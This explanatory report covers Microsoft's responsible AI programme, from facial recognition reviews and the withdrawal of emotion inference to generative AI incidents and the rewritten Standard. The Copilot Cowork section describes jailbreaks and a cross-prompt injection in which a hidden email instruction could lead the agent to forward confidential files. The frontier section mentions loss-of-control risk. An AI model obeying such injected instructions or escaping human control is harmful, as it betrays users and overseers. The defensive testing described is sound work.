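Before the general halt, Microsoft decided such requests through its Sensitive Uses review, and it publishes one case as an example. An unnamed law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group decided each of the three requests separately.

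The group rejected the use of facial recognition in traffic stops because it judged that neither the technology nor the "broader ecosystem" was mature enough to limit the harm when the software made a mistake. A false match could lead to an improper arrest, and research suggested that women and members of minorities would suffer more of these errors. Microsoft explained the problems to the agency, which dropped the idea.

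Some simple arithmetic helps to show why a roadside search is riskier than a check inside a prison. Suppose the software has a probability *p* of wrongly matching a face to any one other person, and that the comparisons are independent. The chance of at least one false match in a database of *N* people is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each comparison has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, a search of 1,000 prisoners has about a 1 per cent chance of producing at least one, and a search of 100,000 suspects has a 63 per cent chance. An operator can require closer matches when searching a larger database, but the software will then miss more of the people it is supposed to find. Bad light and awkward angles at the roadside make errors more likely.

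For the two prison uses, the group allowed a proof of concept, a small trial to find out whether the idea works. Microsoft set four conditions:

- people had to keep appropriate control over the system
- the agency and Microsoft had to exchange feedback
- the agency had to train the staff who would use it
- the agency had to come back to Microsoft before extending the system to anything else

Smith told a similar story at Stanford University in April 2019. According to VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, a Reuters report, he said a Californian agency had wanted to run a face scan "anytime they pulled anyone over". Microsoft refused because the software had learned mostly from pictures of white men, so officers would have held innocent women and minorities more often. It did supply an American prison, because it thought the setting was limited and the technology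 would improve safety. Smith said Microsoft had also declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a non-profit organisation, rated as not free.

The Californian request may well be the one in the training example. A sheriff's department that both patrols roads and holds prisoners would fit, but Microsoft has not named the agency or confirmed a link. The accounts differ slightly on the outcome. Smith said Microsoft refused the request, but according to the training page, the customer decided not to go ahead.

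The prison decision is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's current advice. The Transparency Note advises customers to avoid settings where people cannot freely choose whether to enrol, and prisoners plainly lack that choice. The four conditions address errors and careless operation but not consent.

### What Microsoft withdrew in 2022

The police case concerned one customer, but in June 2022, when it published the new Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft changed Azure Face for all customers. It announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that Azure Face would stop inferring emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It also put facial recognition under its Limited Access policy, which requires customers to get their intended use approved.

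| Feature | New customers, from 21 June 2022 | Existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair, makeup | Not available | Had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them |
| Identification and verification | Must apply for access | Needed approval by 30 June 2023 to continue |
| Face detection, including head pose, glasses and blur | Available without an application | No change |

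Microsoft made an exception for accessibility. It would keep using the withdrawn features in "controlled" settings such as Seeing AI, its app that describes surroundings to people who are blind or have low vision. The exception is defensible, because the app gives a blind person a rough description of someone nearby and does not score that person for an employer or insurer. But the app's guesses about emotion are no more reliable than Azure Face's were, so the case for the exception depends on the lower risk and the benefit to the user.

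Microsoft modeled Limited Access on its handling of Custom Neural Voice, a product that produces a synthetic copy of a person's voice. A Sensitive Uses review had led the company to restrict who could buy it, define acceptable uses and build in technical checks that the speaker was taking part. Under the rules for Azure Face, a customer must already work directly with a Microsoft account team, register, and choose from a list of permitted uses. Microsoft decides who gets access at its "sole discretion" and may ask for the information again later. Permitted commercial uses include opening a bank account remotely, controlling entry to a building and searching a media archive.

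Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* forbids customers to go beyond the use they registered and requires human oversight of decisions that could seriously affect someone. But since April 2023, approved software vendors have been able to issue access tokens to their own clients, who can use the restricted features without Microsoft's formal approval. In those cases, Microsoft depends on the vendor to know what the client is doing.

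The withdrawal has also become less complete. As of May 2026, Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* described only emotion and gender as "retired". It listed age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup as "limited" and said a customer with a "responsible use case" could email the Azure Face team to request them. The Transparency Note of June 2026 still described all seven as retired for general use and reserved for selected accessibility purposes. The first page suggests that a company wanting to estimate shoppers' ages might get access, while the Transparency Note suggests it would not. The two pages agree on emotion and gender, and the code of conduct bars customers from using the service to infer either.

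### Can software read emotion from a face?

Microsoft gave three reasons for withdrawing emotion inference. Experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, the link between expression and feeling did not hold reliably across uses, regions and groups of people, and the technology raised privacy concerns. For the attributes as a whole, it added that customers could misuse them to stereotype or discriminate against people or unfairly deny them services.

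The second reason has strong scientific support. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed more than 1,000 studies of how people move their faces when they feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. They found that people do scowl when angry, or smile when happy, more often than chance would predict. But the link was weak in three ways:

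- **Limited reliability.** People do not consistently make the expected face. On average, adults scowled in fewer than 30 per cent of the cases in which they were angry, so software that looked for scowls would miss most anger.
- **Lack of specificity.** The same face can go with different states. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke.
- **Limited generalisability.** Researchers had not adequately documented how expressions vary with culture and situation.

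The review gives very little support to a general-purpose service that returns an emotion score for one person's photograph and leaves the customer to decide how to use it. It does not rule out that a signal better than chance might be useful for other purposes, such as comparing how two large audiences react to a film.

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Lauren Rhue (2018) ran portraits of 400 professional basketball players through Microsoft's Azure Face and Face++ and compared the emotion scores of Black and white players. On average, Face++ rated the Black players twice as angry as the white players, and Azure Face rated them three times as contemptuous. Rhue also controlled for how much each player smiled, because Black players might have smiled less for the camera. Face++ still rated Black players as angrier. Azure Face rated them as more contemptuous when expressions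 were ambiguous, but this gap disappeared as smiles widened.

Nobody knows what the players were feeling, so the test cannot show which individual scores were wrong. The portraits also came from a narrow group of male athletes. Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust the scores, especially because expressions in many everyday photographs are ambiguous. An employer using such software to screen video interviews could have marked down Black applicants for contempt they did not feel.

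The evidence on emotion does not justify every part of the withdrawal. Microsoft pointed out in its Impact Assessment Guide that detecting a smile is not the same as inferring an emotion, so the case against selling smile detection is that customers could misuse it, for instance by treating smiles as a measure of happiness. The case against gender classification is closer to the case against emotion inference, because it also concerns validity. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that the companies did not explain whether their products were meant to classify gender identity or biological sex, and a team can hardly validate a measurement without knowing what it is measuring.

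### Years on sale, and what stayed on sale

Microsoft added the emotion feature in March 2017. New customers could still sign up for it more than three years after Rhue's test and almost three years after the review by Barrett and colleagues. Existing customers could keep using it for another year. IT Business Edge reported that human rights groups considered emotion AI discriminatory and manipulative.

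Microsoft said it had worked with researchers inside and outside the company to understand the technology's limits and benefits and weigh the trade-offs. It said that teams must now assess validity "upfront" under the Standard's fitness-for-purpose goal, and that it would carefully examine every system meant to infer emotions, whether or not it used faces. This is a reasonable answer about future products, but it does not explain why a feature with such a weak scientific basis went on sale in 2017, or why the company kept selling it after the evidence against it had appeared.

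The other criticism is that Microsoft withdrew the guesses about hair and makeup but went on selling identification, which can do more damage to a person's freedom. Smith had answered that the technology also does good, such as finding missing children, and that if every responsible company left the market, less scrupulous ones would supply it. Microsoft could also argue that a team can measure how often identification software is right, unlike emotion inference, because two photographs either show the same person or they do not.

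That argument addresses the complaint about validity but not the one about surveillance, which grows stronger as the software becomes more accurate. Limited Access is Microsoft's response to that danger. Its published list of permitted uses is a clear improvement on 2020, when the company declined to disclose its criteria for selling facial recognition. Outsiders still have to trust Microsoft to choose its customers well and to notice when one of them breaks the rules.

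### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites the technology's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues described.

Microsoft's decision came more than two and a half years before the EU ban and covers more situations. A shop that wanted to score its customers' moods could no longer buy the feature from Azure Face anywhere in the world, whereas the EU treats most emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools as high-risk but legal. The EU ban covers more products because it applies to every supplier and user in the EU, and to inferences from other biometric data, such as voice, as well as faces. An employer who lost access to Microsoft's feature in 2023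 could have switched to a competitor, but an employer in the EU can no longer do so lawfully.

Microsoft can cut off customers it catches breaking its code of conduct, while companies that break the EU ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Microsoft can also loosen its own rules by editing a web page, as it appears to have done for age and smile, but the EU would have to amend a law.

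## Generative AI, public failures and a rewritten Standard, 2023–2026

The Impact Assessment of 2022 began with a list of a system's uses. Such a list is easier to write for a face-matching service, which does one narrow job, than for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023 and Microsoft put into its Bing search engine, could draft a letter, explain a blood test or write a program, and no team could list all its uses beforehand.

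### GPT-4 before its release

Aether examined GPT-4 early, in one of its "Laser studies". In these studies, experts from several teams spend weeks or months on one emerging technology and report to senior leadership. An earlier study covered GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code. According to Eric Horvitz's website, the study groups advised the product teams months before general release, identified potentially harmful behaviour and recommended safeguards and further research. Horvitz does not list the recommendations or say which ones the teams adopted, so it is hard to judge how much the GPT-4 study changed.

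Microsoft and OpenAI also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or a later deployment. Microsoft said in 2023 that several of the most advanced models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

These reviews did not prevent an embarrassing launch. In February 2023 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose described disturbing conversations with the new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, an old code name. Semafor reported that early testers had already complained of problems. Microsoft replied that it was still testing the chatbot and collecting feedback.

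Microsoft adapted the Standard to generative AI with a set of requirements in 2023 and guidance in 2024 and 2025 on systems that remember their users, handle several kinds of media or operate a computer by themselves.

The Responsible AI Council oversees this work at executive level. Smith and Scott lead its quarterly oversight meetings, and its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the business functions. Leaders in each division put policy changes into practice with the help of the Champions. The programme's leaders also report to a committee of Microsoft's board of directors. Microsoft has described the Council's membership and meeting schedule but has not named a product that the Council delayed or stopped.

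### A layoff and a test in India

In March 2023, Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire Ethics and Society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. Current and former employees said the company no longer had a dedicated team to tie its principles closely to product design.

Microsoft did not deny the layoff. In a statement quoted in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), the company praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said that product teams now had their own people accountable for applying the principles. The Office of Responsible AI stayed in place. Microsoft later reported that its responsible AI community had grown from 350 people to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. That growth is evidence against the idea that Microsoft was abandoning the programme, but it does not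 resolve the employees' narrower complaint about design.

In the second case, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without clearance from the joint safety board, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, heard of it informally after a board meeting.

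Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. In February 2023, Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". That statement could be accurate for 2020 and still omit a later test of GPT-4.

Microsoft's first denial was therefore wrong. The allegation and Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 went through the board's process could both be true, because a review before the worldwide launch would have come too late for people in the Indian test. If clearance was indeed missing, Microsoft had an adequate rule that a team didn't follow.

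### An engineer's complaint and a military customer

In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board to complain about Copilot Designer, an image generator that used OpenAI's technology. He said the tool produced violent and sexualised images, sometimes in response to harmless requests, and that Microsoft had refused to withdraw it until it had better safeguards.

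Microsoft replied that it had internal channels for such concerns and appreciated employees' efforts to test its products. CNBC reproduced the kinds of images Jones described, and Microsoft then blocked some of the prompts. His complaint about the output was well founded, but it is less clear whether the reviewers missed the problem before launch or knew about it and accepted the risk.

Microsoft reported in 2026 that it had updated its whistleblower policy and process over the previous year, partly to cover concerns about AI. It did not mention Jones. The update came more than a year after his letter, and Microsoft already had an anonymous reporting channel in April 2025, so any link between the letter and the update is a guess.

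The fourth case began in August 2025, when the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft said its terms of service did not allow mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired outside lawyers to investigate. In September, Smith said the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

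Microsoft said it had examined its own business records, not the customer's data. The inquiry could therefore establish that the ministry was using storage and AI services, but not everything the unit did with them. The case also exposed a limit of the Sensitive Uses review, which covers proposed uses of AI. A customer may buy ordinary storage, which is not an AI product, and later fill it with intercepted calls and analyse them with AI.

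### The Standard as rewritten

By mid-2026 Microsoft had rewritten the Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The new text sorts requirements in three ways.

| Question | Categories | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| What is Microsoft's role? | Developer Chapter; Deployer Chapter | The first covers Microsoft's own technology, including custom work for customers. The second covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its staff or offers through its websites and products. |
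| What kind of technology is it? | Models; platform services; applications | Examples are MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model; Foundry Agent Service, on which customers build AI agents; and Microsoft 365 Copilot. |
| When does the requirement apply? | Core; scenario | Core requirements apply at each layer. Scenario requirements apply in specific cases, such as frontier models, agents or sensitive interactions. |

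The split between core and scenario requirements partly carries over from version 2, which had nine goals for every system and eight for some. The division by layer is the larger change, and it reflects how Microsoft now assembles products from parts made by different teams or companies.

Microsoft's image generator shows why layers of safeguards matter. The team that trained the MAI-Image models filtered explicit violence and child abuse imagery out of the training data. The Foundry platform added filters for users' requests and the resulting pictures, and Bing Image Creator added its own checks. In testing, the team found that the first model might draw children unprompted, for example when asked for "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter stricter, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures.

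Under the Deployer Chapter, a team first checks the original developer's documentation and determines whether the application is a Restricted or Sensitive Use. A Restricted Use cannot proceed, and a Sensitive Use goes to review. The team then assesses how people might use or misuse the application, adds safeguards, and records the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. This last step improves on the 2022 template, which had no line for accepting the remaining risk. However, Microsoft describes this step only for the Deployer Chapter, and most of the products it sells fall under the other chapter.

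Microsoft has published summaries of the new Standard but apparently not the full text. In March 2026 *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a guide for customers, still referred readers who wanted the whole Standard to the "general requirements", the title of version 2. The overview gives the number of goals as 14, which matches version 2's 17 goals without the three on privacy, security and accessibility.

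Outsiders therefore know less about the current rules than they did about the 2022 rules. For example, they can't tell whether a team must still document the largest performance gap it will accept between demographic groups.

### Sensitive interactions and frontier models

The new Sensitive Interactions Policy, one set of scenario requirements, covers systems that hold open-ended conversations, remember people and adapt to them across sessions. A lonely or distressed person may come to depend on such a system or trust it too much. Teams must prevent the system from acting like a human, set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and give young people stronger protection.

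The safeguards for consumer products include filters, prepared responses to talk of suicide or self-harm, age limits and parental controls. The policy will probably be awkward to apply, because memory and personalisation are also features Microsoft promotes.

The scenario requirements for the most capable models lead teams to the same expectations as the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate policy that Microsoft first published in February 2025. The original framework tracked three dangerous capabilities:

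- significant help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- significant help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks
- the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research

Microsoft rates a model's risk for these capabilities. It may deploy a low- or medium-risk model with appropriate safeguards, but a high- or critical-risk model needs further review and stronger protection first. Microsoft told the OECD in 2025 that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. This promise is firmer than anything in version 2 of the Standard, although Microsoft itself decides what counts as sufficient.

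An update in early 2026 clarified how the company tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop a system. In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes the update as a way "to address loss of control risks" but notes elsewhere that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". These statements are consistent only if Microsoft was already managing these risks and has now put more of its existing practice in writing.

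### Copilot Cowork under review

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Employees can ask it to send emails with attachments or arrange meetings within Microsoft 365. It qualified for a Sensitive Use review because it can take actions as well as answer questions.

The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses, began by identifying the main risks. Cowork might produce harmful content or make mistakes. Users might trick it into ignoring its safety rules, which is called a jailbreak. In a cross-prompt injection attack, someone other than the user tricks it. For example, an outsider could send an email with a hidden instruction to forward confidential files, and the agent might obey it while summarising the inbox.

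The product team then tested Cowork against these risks and added safeguards. Cowork can access only the data and functions its user can already access. It treats outside material with caution and warns the user about suspected attacks. It refuses to judge an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics, and it labels its work as AI-assisted.

It must also ask before sending or changing anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. This exception is convenient but weakens the protection. Someone who tells Cowork to "reply to all of today's customer emails" may have approved dozens of messages without reading them, and one of those customers' emails could contain an attack.

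Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June, with a document describing its uses and limits. The company says the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", but does not name the system or version it used for comparison. The case study makes the procedure much easier to understand, but Microsoft gives no success rate for the attacks, so customers could not use it to estimate how often one would succeed.

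### What the figures count

Microsoft has published a Responsible AI Transparency Report each year since 2024. The 2026 edition gives these totals:

| Activity | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Use submissions | More than 1,900 | Since 2019 |
| Sensitive Use submissions | More than 450 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Generative AI reviews | Nearly 2,500 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| AI Red Team operations | More than 100 | 2025 |
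| Submissions to the Microsoft Security Response Center | More than 11,000 | 2025 |

About 24 per cent of all Sensitive Use submissions came in the latest year. Submissions have risen from roughly 11 a month between July 2019 and January 2021 to about 38 a month. This may mean that Microsoft is building more risky products, that employees have become better at reporting them, or both. More than 30 per cent of the latest cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30 per cent were custom projects for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences.

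Microsoft conducts almost 50 generative AI reviews a week, so it sorts them by risk. An employee answers a few factual questions, and software then selects the requirements that apply. This saves experts' time, but a wrong answer could mean that a risky product gets too light a review. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such errors.

The breakdown covers subjects and customers but not outcomes, so it does not show how many of the 450 cases reviewers turned down. Horvitz's website confirms that reviews have led Microsoft to decline or limit some customer projects, but it gives no numbers. The company does not appear to have published a count of refusals for any year.

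Microsoft is more open about problems after release. Of the 11,000 security submissions, more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 28 per cent of cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13 per cent as harm caused by AI. In one incident, outside researchers discovered that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in another set of logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

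### What an ISO certificate covers

Certification against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, provides some outside checking. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot among the certified products.

ISO 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's management system. An auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, keeps records, audits itself and corrects its failures. The auditor samples evidence that staff follow these procedures for the products the certificate covers.

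The certificate is useful evidence because someone outside Microsoft has seen internal records that the public cannot see. It does not show that Copilot's answers are accurate, that its error rates are similar across groups or that it can withstand a new attack. It also does not mean that the auditor agreed with each decision to release a product. A customer with a particular worry, such as leaks of patient data, would need separate tests.

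### Aether's present role

Aether still exists but is now peripheral to the formal structure. The 2026 report's account of people and processes names the Council, the division leaders, the Champions and the board committee, but not Aether. The Artificial Intelligence overview does list Aether among the groups of researchers who keep the programme up to date.

Aether still advises on new technology, but in 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies programme to examine new capabilities, such as memory and agents that operate computers, before formal policy covers them. Microsoft has not explained how the two divide this work, though Aether can draw more directly on researchers and the Office can turn its conclusions into company rules.

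### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI, the division under Mustafa Suleyman that develops the company's own MAI models, opened a public consultation on a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The draft runs to 37 pages and should guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models, Reuters reported in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

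The Standard sets out what employees must assess, document and get reviewed. The Code concerns the behaviour of the models themselves, and Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, describes a clear chain of command and constraints intended to keep people in control. An MAI model would presumably have to follow the Code while its developers followed the Standard.

Microsoft has not publicly explained that relationship or said which document would prevail in a conflict. *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), Microsoft AI's announcement of the consultation, presents the Code as one for MAI models, but Microsoft's products also use models from OpenAI and others. Copilot, which the Standard governs, could therefore run on a model that the Code does not cover.

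Suleyman also called on AI companies to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties". He told Herrera that they would first have to find a neutral evaluator, agree on what access it should have and settle the details with regulators. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join any forthcoming safety pact.
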